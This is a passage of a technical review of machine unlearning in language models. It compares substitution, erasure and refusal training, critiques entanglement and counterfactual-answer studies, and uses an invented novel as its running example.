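# When to replace knowledge in a language model instead of erasing it: fiction, personal information, factual claims and hazardous knowledge

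## What it means to substitute, erase or refuse

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model stop giving out particular knowledge, such as the text of a novel or a private person's address, without damaging the rest of the model. A developer can train the model to give a different answer (substitution), try to take the knowledge out of it (erasure), or train it to decline (refusal training). *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their data, and nobody knew how to do that to a neural network. Researchers later applied unlearning to copyrighted text, outdated claims and dangerous technical knowledge.

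### How a language model holds a fact

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each layer, the network converts the preceding text into long lists of numbers called representations. It uses the last of these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

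All of this depends on the weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. They show the network text and adjust the weights in small steps so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts after the main run. Neither process gives a fact its own entry in the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, stresses that nobody can locate a training example in the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

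So developers work through examples. The forget set is a collection of texts or questions that stands for the knowledge to be lost, and the retain set stands for everything that should stay as it was. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual objective, which fine-tuning tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = (forget loss, averaged over the forget set) + λ × (retain loss, averaged over the retain set)

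The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction loss or a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from the original ones. The number λ sets how much weight the retain loss gets. Without this second term the task is trivial, because ruining the model would also stop it from producing the unwanted information.

A retain set that is close to the erased knowledge can weaken the erasure. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a 2024 paper on hazardous knowledge, collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts to protect those subjects, but found that its method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because the closer material helped the model relearn what it had just lost.

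### One question, six ways of training

The methods differ in the forget loss. As an example, suppose a model was trained on text that included an invented novel, *Lanterns at Corve*. When asked "What does Ida Voss do for a living?", the model answers "She is a glassblower", giving "glassblower" a probability of 0.9. In the table, p is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The last column contains illustrations, not test results.

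| Method | Forget loss | A possible answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p(true answer) | "She is a a a a" |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), for the true answer | "She is a weaver", or broken text |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | squared distance between the representation and a fixed random vector | a vague or made-up trade |
| Refusal training | −log p(refusal) | "I don't know." |
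| Generic substitution | −log p(likely guess) | "She is a teacher." |
| Counterfactual substitution | −log p(invented fact) | "She is a harbor pilot." |

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training raised the probability of "glassblower", so the developer now takes steps that lower it. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so even when the probability of "glassblower" is almost zero, the loss can still improve, and each further step disturbs the weights as much as the one before. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent by itself in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, and the model ended up producing gibberish.

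NPO, the paper's fix, has a gradient that points the same way as gradient ascent's but shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β set to 1, the first step is as large as in gradient ascent. When the probability of "glassblower" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.009, the step is only about 2 percent as large as gradient ascent's would be. The model still drifts, but far more slowly, and in the paper's experiments it produced more readable answers than with gradient ascent.

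Neither formula specifies what should replace "glassblower". The probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing 0.9 goes to other words, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why such models produce nonsense or made-up answers. The paper also argues that making one string of tokens less likely is a poor proxy for removing the knowledge behind it. This second problem matters more to a developer who wants erasure, because a model that no longer produces "glassblower" may still describe Ida at her furnace.

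RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works further inside. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast simply: NPO operates on the model's outputs and RMU on its hidden representations. In the form given by *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training pushes the representations of forget-set text toward one fixed random vector, while a retain term holds those of other text near their original values. (An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a less arbitrary direction. It compared the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some subject with those on "You are an expert at" it, and pushed toward the novice.)

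*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses the example of a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU fully succeeds, the later layers receive the same vector for both parents, so the model has to give the same occupation for both or none for either. The same would happen with Ida Voss and her brother. RMU therefore changes more than the wording of an answer, but the model's developer can't choose the new answer.

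The remaining methods, refusal training and both kinds of substitution, do specify a reply, and they train the model by raising the probability of that reply to the question. Zhang and colleagues list them as one loss, in which the reply is any "uninformed" response, whether "I don't know" or sensible-looking invented text. A common variant, direct preference optimization, shows the model two replies and trains it to favor one over the other. *Beyond Forgetting* describes a version that favors a refusal over the true answer. A developer can also use an invented fact as the favored reply. NPO is direct preference optimization without a favored reply.

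The developer chooses between refusing and substituting when she writes the replies in the training data. For a generic substitute, she writes what a model not trained on the novel would probably guess Ida's job to be, such as "teacher". In the best-known attempt, on the Harry Potter books, another model generated the alternative text. Liu illustrates it with an example in which Harry studies baking instead of magic. For a counterfactual substitute, the developer invents a specific job, such as "harbor pilot", and must then decide what Ida was doing at the furnace in chapter three. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that some developers train on question-and-answer pairs and others on whole passages that include the invented facts.

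### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers usually test whether unlearning has worked by comparing the model with a retrained model, one built from scratch on the same data minus the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as behaving like that retrained model. The definition is appealing because a model can't be influenced by text it was never trained on.

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison, so researchers built small test cases where retraining is affordable. *TOFU* (2024) uses biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all of them and another on all but a few, then make the first model unlearn those few and test whether it still differs from the second. With the unlearning methods of the time, statistical tests could easily tell the two models apart. NPO, a later method, did better on the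 same benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues call its results reasonable even when half of the data had to be unlearned.

This standard is a sound test of a method, but it can't guide the choice between substitution, erasure and refusal, because nobody can say in advance how the retrained model would answer. If asked about Ida Voss, a model that never saw *Lanterns at Corve* may reply that it has no information, say "teacher", or guess from the title that she makes lanterns. Liu raises the same problem with a real name, asking what a model should say Joe Biden is, if not a politician. The model could guess at random, generalize from similar names or be confidently wrong, and Liu concludes that the practitioner may have to decide. By this standard, a refusal and a plausible invention can be equally good forgetting. The standard does count somewhat against counterfactual substitution, since a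 model that never saw the novel would be unlikely to call Voss a harbor pilot every time.

Deciding what to leave out is also difficult. Ida's trade appears in the novel, but also in reviews, in school essays and on fan sites, so removing the book alone does not remove the fact. Removing everything that resembles it takes away far more than anyone asked for. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator that its developers trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It never received an unlicensed studio image of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because it learned from people's own photographs, some of them likely taken at Disney World. Similarly, a model may still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

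For some targets, researchers decide in advance what the model should be able to do, regardless of what a retrained model would do. The WMDP questions have four options each, so Shkabrii and colleagues define success as a score of 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

### Changing the answers and changing the weights

This disagreement about standards reflects two different aims, which Bogen and colleagues call removal and suppression. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, while suppression makes particular content less likely to appear in the outputs. Either can succeed without the other. CommonCanvas achieves removal without suppression. A model that answers "harbor pilot" every time may achieve suppression without removal, since the training only required the new answer to score higher than the old one.

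They use "removal" only for retraining from scratch and for certain schemes that let retraining take less computation, for instance by training separate models on separate shares of the data, so that a deletion request affects only one of them. They use "suppression" for nearly everything else that developers do to a finished language model, including further training meant to make it forget. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU would all count as suppression, as would refusal training and substitution.

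None of the six methods comes with a guarantee, but developers still have reason to care about the difference between RMU and refusal training. RMU is meant to disturb the internal states from which the model computes its answer, whereas refusal training rewards the model for saying it won't answer. Testing how easily someone can get the old answer back shows how well RMU has worked. Erasure is therefore best understood as an aim that a method may achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

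A developer can also suppress knowledge without changing the model's weights, by putting a filter around the model or adding a detector that scores each incoming question and rewrites those that score above a threshold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such systems preserve the model's other abilities and give coherent replies, but object that the knowledge remains in the model, where a sufficiently clever prompt can reach it. Another drawback is that a filter must contain some description of Ida's trade to block it.

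Which aim matters depends on the reason for the request. Liu separates access revocation, where an owner wants private or copyrighted data back, from model correction, where the developer wants to remove stale, toxic or dangerous material. Revocation may require proof that the data is gone, while for correction it can often be enough that the model behaves well. Bogen and colleagues observe that the two aims diverge even within privacy. A person who objects that a company used her data without consent may want it out of the training set and not care what the model says. Another person may care only that strangers stop getting her phone number.

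### Four questions to ask of a target

No method is best for every target. The choice depends on four things that a developer can find out, at least roughly, before any training.

1. How entangled is the target with other knowledge? A minor character's trade supports little else. The fact that Biden was president runs through news reports, books and private messages, and Liu asks whether a request to forget Biden extends to the color of his cat.

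2. Can anyone write a consistent substitute? Ye and colleagues describe training sets in which one passage has the novelist Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. They call this knowledge conflict and connect it with a high retain cost, meaning accuracy lost on the retain set for each unit lost on the forget set. They also report hallucination spillover, a rise in invented answers on subjects that have nothing to do with the target.

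3. What does the law, or the person making the request, expect? If the demand is for removal, a well-made substitute may answer a question that nobody asked.

4. Who would be misled? Gu and colleagues hold that an invented answer misleads users more than an admission of ignorance does, and they count substitution as dishonest for that reason. They do allow for varied answers in creative tasks, and restrict their demand for consistency to factual or high-risk settings. But that allowance concerns variety, and a reader who asks what happens in an existing novel is asking a factual question about it. A wrong trade for Ida Voss may cost a student a mark in an essay, while a wrong account of a withdrawn painkiller could injure someone.

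## Measuring how strongly the target knowledge is connected to other knowledge

A developer can start measuring how entangled the target knowledge is with other knowledge by examining the text the model learned it from. If two people or places often appear together in that text, the model has probably learned to associate them, and a question about one may lead it to recall facts about the other. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, turned this idea into a score and tested whether the score predicts which facts a model still recalls after unlearning.

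### Scoring a question

The score depends on a co-mention graph. To build it, the developer lists the entities in the source text (characters, places, objects and events) and connects any two that appear in the same passage. For the Harry Potter books, Shah and colleagues treated each chapter as a passage, and for US senators they used Wikipedia articles. For example, suppose *Lanterns at Corve* has four chapters.

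| Chapter | Entities in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ida Voss, Tomas Voss, Corve |
| 2 | Tomas Voss, Pell |
| 3 | Ida Voss, Corve, the furnace |
| 4 | Pell, Skerry Light |

Tomas is Ida's brother, Pell is a harbor master and Skerry Light is a lighthouse. Connecting each pair of entities that share a chapter gives seven connections among six entities. Ida and the lighthouse never share a chapter, but Ida connects to it in three steps, through Tomas and then Pell.

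Next the developer picks the anchors, which are the entities at the center of the subject. This example has only one, Ida Voss. The distance-weighted influence score of a question is

score = sum of freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n), over every entity n that the question names

Here freq(n) is the number of times entity n appears in the question, and hops(n) is the number of steps from n to the nearest anchor. An anchor is zero steps from itself, so it counts in full.

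| Question | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What does Ida Voss do for a living? | 0.85⁰ | 1.00 |
| Who looks after Skerry Light? | 0.85³ | 0.61 |
| Did Ida Voss and Tomas leave Corve before Pell reached Skerry Light? | 0.85⁰ + 0.85¹ + 0.85¹ + 0.85² + 0.85³ | 4.04 |

The last question scores highest mainly because it names five things. Adding the lighthouse to a question raises the score by 0.61, and replacing the lighthouse with Ida raises it by 0.39. So the number of names affects the score more than their closeness to the center of the story.

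The formula also doesn't use the answer. "What color are Ida Voss's eyes?" gets the same 1.00 as the question about her trade, although a whole chapter depends on her trade and nothing depends on the color of her eyes. A developer therefore can't judge from this score alone how much other knowledge depends on a fact.

Shah and colleagues also computed eight other measures, such as the number of connections among the named entities, but these added little to the predictions. They compared three of the eight with the distance-weighted score and found correlations of 0.97 or 0.98.

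### Harry Potter and the senators

For the main experiment, Shah and colleagues built one graph from the seven Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They prepared 300 prompts on each subject, with four wordings per prompt, and tested them on four models, all small by current standards, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. They compared generic substitution, using the earlier Harry Potter method, with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty, a retain loss based on drift in the output probabilities.

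Before unlearning, the models recalled more when a prompt had a higher score, with average correlations between +0.39 and +0.51. After generic substitution, the best-connected knowledge was still the easiest to recall, but the correlation fell to between +0.16 and +0.33. Gradient ascent did the most damage to the best-connected knowledge, and the correlation turned negative for every model on both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25.

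Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method changes the weights. Substitution leaves the route to the old answer largely intact, so the connections that helped recall before still do. Gradient ascent damages the weights used by each fact in the forget set, and because a well-connected fact shares weights with many of the others, the damage from all of them accumulates in those shared weights.

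That account is plausible, but a simpler one also fits. Gradient ascent repeatedly lowers the probability of names that recur throughout the forget set. A prompt full of these names may then get a broken reply, regardless of how the model stores the underlying facts.

The correlations are also modest. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. At its strongest, the score accounts for 26 percent of the variation in recall before unlearning, 11 percent after substitution and 6 percent after gradient ascent. This is enough to identify a group of riskier questions, but not to predict how the model will respond to any one of them.

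Shah and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict, before any unlearning, which prompts would still get factual replies afterward. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt that gets a factual reply above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored up to 0.834 on prompts about subjects it was trained on. It scored 0.69 when trained on Harry Potter and tested on the senators, and 0.65 the other way around. A developer with a new forget target has no earlier results on that target to train on, so should expect the lower scores.

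### Does the score cause the difference?

A correlation can't show that entanglement itself changes what a model recalls, so Shah and colleagues ran an intervention. For each subject, they had a language model rewrite 100 prompts with low scores and 100 with high scores to change the scores while keeping the meaning close to the original. After generic substitution, raising the low scores increased recall from 11 to 69 percent, and lowering the high scores cut it from 74 to 12 percent. After gradient ascent, raising the low scores instead cut recall from 13 to 4 percent, and lowering the high scores increased it from 37 to 62 percent.

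These effects are large, and their directions match the correlations. But the rewriting changed more than the score. One original prompt named Senators Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry, and its low-scoring version was "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation." The new version doesn't identify the senators, so a change in recall may reflect the missing information.

The starting values after gradient ascent are odd too. Before rewriting, the high-scoring prompts had a recall of 37 percent and the low-scoring ones 13 percent, the opposite of what one would expect from a negative correlation. The experiment shows that the wording of a prompt matters a great deal after either method, but it is weak evidence about how the model organizes its knowledge.

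### Why fiction may only look easier to replace

The models recalled less about Harry Potter than about the senators after unlearning, especially after generic substitution. The two graphs provide little evidence that substitution suits fiction because fictional knowledge has fewer connections.

| | Harry Potter | US senators |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,296 | 1,550 |
| Connections | 35,922 | 53,835 |
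| Share of possible pairs with a connection | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Average connections per entity | 55 | 69 |
| Mean recall after generic substitution | 14.8% | 30.8% |
| Mean recall after gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.1% | 20.0% |

The senators graph and the Harry Potter graph have nearly equal density in the usual sense, the share of possible pairs that are connected, although Shah and colleagues describe the senators graph as denser. The average entity in the senators graph does have more connections, partly because the graph is larger and each entity has more others to connect with. The choice of passage also affects the number of connections. A chapter of a novel and a Wikipedia article differ in length and in how many names they contain, and splitting the chapters into scenes would have produced a sparser Harry Potter graph without changing anything in the models.

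Recall after unlearning also depends on how much the models knew beforehand. Shah and colleagues give recall before unlearning directly for one case, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 on the senators, where it was 55.5 percent. Generic substitution barely worked in this case, lowering recall to 50.6 percent, while gradient ascent lowered it to 29.4 percent. For the other cases, they report how many percentage points recall fell on direct questions.

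| Model | Harry Potter, substitution | Senators, substitution | Harry Potter, gradient ascent | Senators, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 27 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22 | 29 | 37 | 36 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19 | 8 | 42 | 32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 18 | 5 | 41 | 27 |

Substitution removed more knowledge of the senators than of Harry Potter on the two smaller models, but the reverse was true on the two larger ones. The graphs come from the source texts and are the same for all four models, so if the number of connections alone decided the outcome, the order should not depend on the model.

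Adding the average fall in recall to the average final recall should give the models' recall before unlearning, but the result differs between the two methods. For Harry Potter, it is about 36 percent using the substitution figures and about 52 percent using the gradient ascent figures, even though both methods started with the same models. For the senators, the two estimates are 49 and 52 percent. The falls cover only direct questions, while the averages may include other wordings, which could explain the mismatch. Without published figures for recall before unlearning, we can't rule out that the models knew less about Harry Potter than about the senators to begin with.

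The scoring of replies may have widened the gap between the subjects. Shah and colleagues used three OpenAI models as judges, after calibrating them against human ratings. According to the printed instructions, the judges saw the reply but not the question or the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of the reply was objectively verifiable. A model that avoided the question but made some other true statement about a senator could score well. A judge might also treat a correct statement about a wizard as fabricated.

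Even when the entanglement score is equal, the subject itself still has an effect in the statistical model, with a coefficient of +0.44. Many other differences could explain this. Senators appear in news reports, voting records and biographies, while most of a model's knowledge of Harry Potter comes from one series of books and the writing about it. The two sets of prompts also have different authors. Two subjects are too few to separate these influences, and senators are a poor guide to private people, who appear in far fewer texts. The comparison gives developers good reason to test the best-connected questions most heavily after substitution, but it doesn't establish that fiction as a whole is safe to substitute.

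### When related facts give the answer away

Another way to measure entanglement is to test whether the model can still work out the target fact from related knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for such leftover knowledge. For example, a model that no longer calls Ida a glassblower may still know about her furnace.

They took 200 facts that each model already knew. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts from Wikipedia and similar sources. The models were Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion. After making a model forget the facts, they asked it about related statements up to three steps away and had it answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept only the statements that the model affirmed with reasonable confidence. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how firmly the forgotten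 fact followed from those statements. The effectiveness of the unlearning is the average fall in this rating as a proportion of its value before unlearning, so 1 means that nothing supports the fact any longer and 0 means no change.

One of the forgotten facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. The model was no longer confident of this when asked directly, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. The inference is a good guess but not certain, since an architect can work for a company without designing all of its buildings.

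Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods in 40 settings. When they counted related facts as well as the target itself, effectiveness fell by at least 20 percent in most settings and by over 30 percent in more than half. Some of the largest percentage drops come from settings where hardly any forgetting had taken place. For instance, the effectiveness of training on random labels fell by 74 percent in one setting on Llama, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

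There was a trade-off between forgetting the target and damaging nearby knowledge. Full gradient ascent on question-and-answer pairs scored 0.622 on Llama even with related facts included, but the model then gave the same answer as before on only 26 percent of the nearby facts it was supposed to keep. Most settings that preserved nearby facts also preserved the facts from which the target could be inferred. NPO was a partial exception. One setting scored 0.585 on Llama and left 94 percent of nearby answers unchanged, but the same setting scored 0.004 on Qwen.

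Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested for the problem with questions instead of a judge's inferences. Their benchmark takes facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense links such as what an object is used for. They trained the model to forget using only direct questions, then tested it with direct questions, reversed questions and questions that combine two or three facts. For example, a direct question might ask for a country's capital, and its reversed form asks which country has that capital. The score is one minus the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the reply, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on Wikidata facts.

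| | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Questions combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

NPO removed well over half of the direct answers but had little effect on the reversed questions. The results differed on Mistral-7B, where NPO scored above 0.99 on direct questions and 0.730 on reversed ones, so a developer has to repeat the test on her own model.

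NEDS, the method Dahal and colleagues propose, combines NPO with training on about ten related facts that the model should keep, to stop the forgetting from spreading. They interpret its perfect score as a sign that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden, but other results in the paper make that doubtful. After NEDS, the model still gave the words of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.79, down from 0.94. In another experiment on 400 questions with the same model, the standard version of NEDS scored only 0.062 on direct questions, about the same as with no unlearning. A developer shouldn't rely on the perfect score until someone explains the difference.

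Commonsense links were harder to remove than Wikidata facts. Gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect on them, and Dahal and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is more deeply embedded in the weights. This is consistent with the training text, where a film's director may appear in a few thousand documents but what a knife is used for comes up in far more, mostly without explanation.

Neither benchmark includes generic or counterfactual substitution, so the size of the problem for those methods is unknown. The mechanism should apply to them at least as strongly. If a model calls Ida a teacher but still describes her evenings at the furnace, a reader can infer the original answer and has reason to doubt the replacement.

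### Entanglement inside the model

Co-mention graphs and related questions are indirect evidence about the model's internals. Collateral damage should depend on whether the model uses the same internal structure for the forget target and for the knowledge it is supposed to keep. Dahal and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared representations. The retained facts they chose were more than three steps from the forgotten ones in the database, but some still had similar representations. After unlearning, the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter.

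Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a more direct test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on the same text from English Wikipedia. They varied how far each model kept biology separate from everything else, rather than comparing facts within one model. Biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the training text.

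To separate the subjects, Wybitul and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved part. They switched that part off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network. They trained six models, using this procedure for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They then compared the models' representations of biology and non-biology articles and confirmed that more of this training pushed the two further apart, with the biggest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

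They then made all six models unlearn biology with three methods and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. They measured retain cost as the increase in prediction loss on retained text for a fixed increase on biology text, which is closely related to the accuracy ratio. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most separated models had a retain cost about four times lower than the model with no separation. RMU showed the same fourfold difference, although it did very little damage to any of the models. The third method trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the retain cost was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped.

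Damage to neighboring subjects also matters, because a developer rarely has a retain set that covers everything near the target. Wybitul and colleagues measured this damage on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which they left out of the unlearning data. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the model with no separation as to the well-separated ones. RMU showed no clear pattern.

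This is stronger evidence than the comparison of wizards and senators, since the text and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But the special training may have changed more about the models than their entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. They also studied only one subject, in models far smaller than commercial ones, and didn't test substitution. Generic substitution may depend less on separation than gradient ascent does, because it leaves more of the existing structure in place. However, the remaining structure may also make the old answer easier to recover.

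Few developers can retrain a model to separate one subject from the rest, but they can measure the overlap in a finished model. They can run passages from the forget set and the retain set through it and compare the average representations, as Wybitul and colleagues did with 1,024 passages. The results can be used to compare two models on the same pair of subjects, but their absolute values aren't comparable across pairs, so a developer can't use them to tell whether a novel is more entangled than a medical claim. To choose between targets, a developer would learn more by briefly trying the planned method on each one and measuring the loss of retained knowledge on nearby facts left out of the training.

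## Writing a consistent substitute, and what the training costs

Substitution requires new answers, often hundreds, and the easiest way to get them is to have a language model write them. The developer gives it one question at a time with the true answer and asks for a false one. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) used the same model that was supposed to forget. They showed it a question and its answer from TOFU, a collection of fictitious author biographies, and asked for a different answer with the details changed but still plausible. They repeated this five times per question.

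One fictitious author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a father who is a civil engineer and a mother who is unemployed. In the first alternative, the parents were a florist and a chef. In the second, the father was a chef and the mother a scientist. The third repeated the second, and the last two introduced a dentist, a financial advisor, an audiologist and a veterinarian.

Each of these is a counterfactual substitute, but training on all five instead of one spreads the probability over several guesses, which is closer to how a model that never read the biography might answer. After training, the model answered that the father was an actor and the mother a military officer, which matches none of the five.

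### Pushing the old answer down

Mekala and colleagues argue for substitution by describing the problems with the other methods. Gradient ascent and NPO supply no new answer, and refusal training supplies the same few words for every question. Those words are very unlike what the model would normally write, so training on them has to change the weights more than training on an invented answer to the same question.

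Their method, AltPO, is a form of direct preference optimization with the invented answer as the favored reply. If a is the probability of the invented answer, p the probability of the true one, and a₀ and p₀ are the same probabilities in the original model, then

forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(β × log(a/a₀) − β × log(p/p₀))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the invented answer becomes more likely or the true answer less likely. Suppose the probability of the invented answer for Ida Voss's trade, "harbor pilot", rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and that of the true answer, "glassblower", falls from 0.9 to 0.09. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 13.9 to 9.8. AltPO adds a retain loss to this one.

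The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning a tenth of the TOFU authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. A value above 0.05 means the test found no statistically significant difference between them. For the last column, a language model judged whether replies about the forgotten authors made sense and fit the question.

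| | Forget quality | Usefulness on other subjects | Sensible replies about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Preference training toward refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO and NPO were about equally effective at making the model forget. AltPO's advantage was that the model's replies were readable, although they sometimes altered an author's name slightly.

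Mekala and colleagues also tried training on the invented answers without training the model away from the true ones. Forget quality then fell below one in a hundred billion. The model had learned the new answers, but the old ones remained far more likely than in a model that had never seen them. This matters for generic substitution because the original Harry Potter method also trains only on replacement text. It may partly explain why Shah and colleagues found so much knowledge of the senators intact afterward.

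### Contradicting the model on purpose

*MEOW* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that too much conflicting information makes people give up a belief, and that the same might work on a language model. GPT-4 wrote several "inverted facts" for each fact in the forget set. To choose among them, the researchers measured how well the target model could already reproduce each one. They gave it the question and the start of the invented answer, let it continue, and counted how many words matched the rest of that answer. They repeated this with five more tokens of the answer each time and averaged the results. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring inverted facts, without a retain set and without explicitly training it to make the true answer less likely.

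On Llama-2-7B, MEOW's forget quality was 0.87 for 5% of the authors and 0.63 for 10%. Choosing the invented answers by score helped, but even a random choice reached 0.59 on the larger set. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero result Mekala and colleagues got from training on invented answers alone. A likely explanation is that MEOW changed the weights more. The model's usefulness on other subjects fell from 0.62 to about 0.51, while it didn't fall in the AltPO experiment.

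Both papers tested different numbers of alternatives. With AltPO, forget quality was 0.06 for one alternative per question, 0.10 for two, 0.74 for five and 0.25 for ten. The model also became less confident, with the average probability of its replies falling from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.65 with ten. Mekala and colleagues count this as a benefit because a developer can filter out uncertain answers. In MEOW, usefulness declined steadily as the number of alternatives rose from one to seven, while forget quality followed no clear pattern. Five alternatives seem a reasonable starting point, but the right number depends on the model.

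### Models that show their reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the forgotten fact can appear in those steps even if the final answer omits it. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) therefore has the model generate a false answer and then a chain of reasoning that leads to it. After initial training on these texts, the model answers the questions again in each of several rounds, and training favors the invented reasoning and answer over the model's new response. If a fact leaks in one round, the next round trains the model against repeating it.

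The test used 260 questions about public figures that a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights could answer, half of them to forget and half to keep. R²MU is a version of RMU that also disturbs the representations of the reasoning steps. A language model judge assigns the leak score, which measures how much of the forgotten information appears in the reasoning.

| | Correct on forget set | Leak score | Correct on retain set |
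|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| Refusal in the final answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| R²MU | 35% | 0.45 | 70% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

The abstract claims that CiPO removes the knowledge completely, but the model still answered almost a third of the forget questions correctly. The retained accuracy is the better result. It also held up on a second model, at 74 percent compared with 78 percent before unlearning. However, the retain loss seems to have used the same questions that Li and colleagues then tested, and a model can be expected to keep facts it is trained on during unlearning. The test gives much less information about neighboring facts outside the retain set.

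The warm-up alone produced almost no forgetting, which is consistent with Mekala and colleagues' findings on training only on new answers. The method also gives the developer more to keep consistent. For example, if the invented reasoning is that Ida must be a harbor pilot because she brings a ship into Corve in chapter three, the developer has to keep that invented scene consistent as well as her trade.

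### How invented facts come to contradict each other

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the life of Elin Sund, an imaginary poet, and has another model invent each replacement fact separately.

| | True | Invented separately | Invented together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Bergen | Lima in one passage, Osaka in another | Lima |
| Country of birth | Norway | Norway | Peru |
| First school | a village school near Bergen | a village school near Cardiff | a village school near Lima |
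| Mother's work | taught at that school | taught in Bergen all her life | taught at that school |
| Elin's year of birth | 1951 | 1938 | 1938 |
| Mother's year of birth | 1925 | 1941 | 1912 |

Ye and colleagues call the clash between Lima and Osaka an explicit conflict, because two passages give different values for the same fact. The other clashes are implicit. Each new year of birth is plausible alone, but together they make the mother three years younger than her daughter. Changing the birthplace to Lima also means changing the country, and probably the school. If the school changes, the mother's job has to change too, and someone then has to decide how the family came to live there.

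Implicit conflicts are hard to find because no single passage contains the mistake. One passage may mention only the daughter's age and another only the mother's. Comparing every pair among 500 passages would take 124,750 comparisons and would still miss contradictions that involve three facts.

To see how such conflicts affect training, Ye and colleagues computed each passage's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights, and compared the gradients in pairs. Fewer than 10 percent of pairs pointed in opposing directions for true passages about a person, compared with nearly half for passages invented separately. Opposing updates partly cancel out, so the weights move back and forth, which may damage unrelated knowledge without making the model forget much more.

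### Retain cost on 200 public figures

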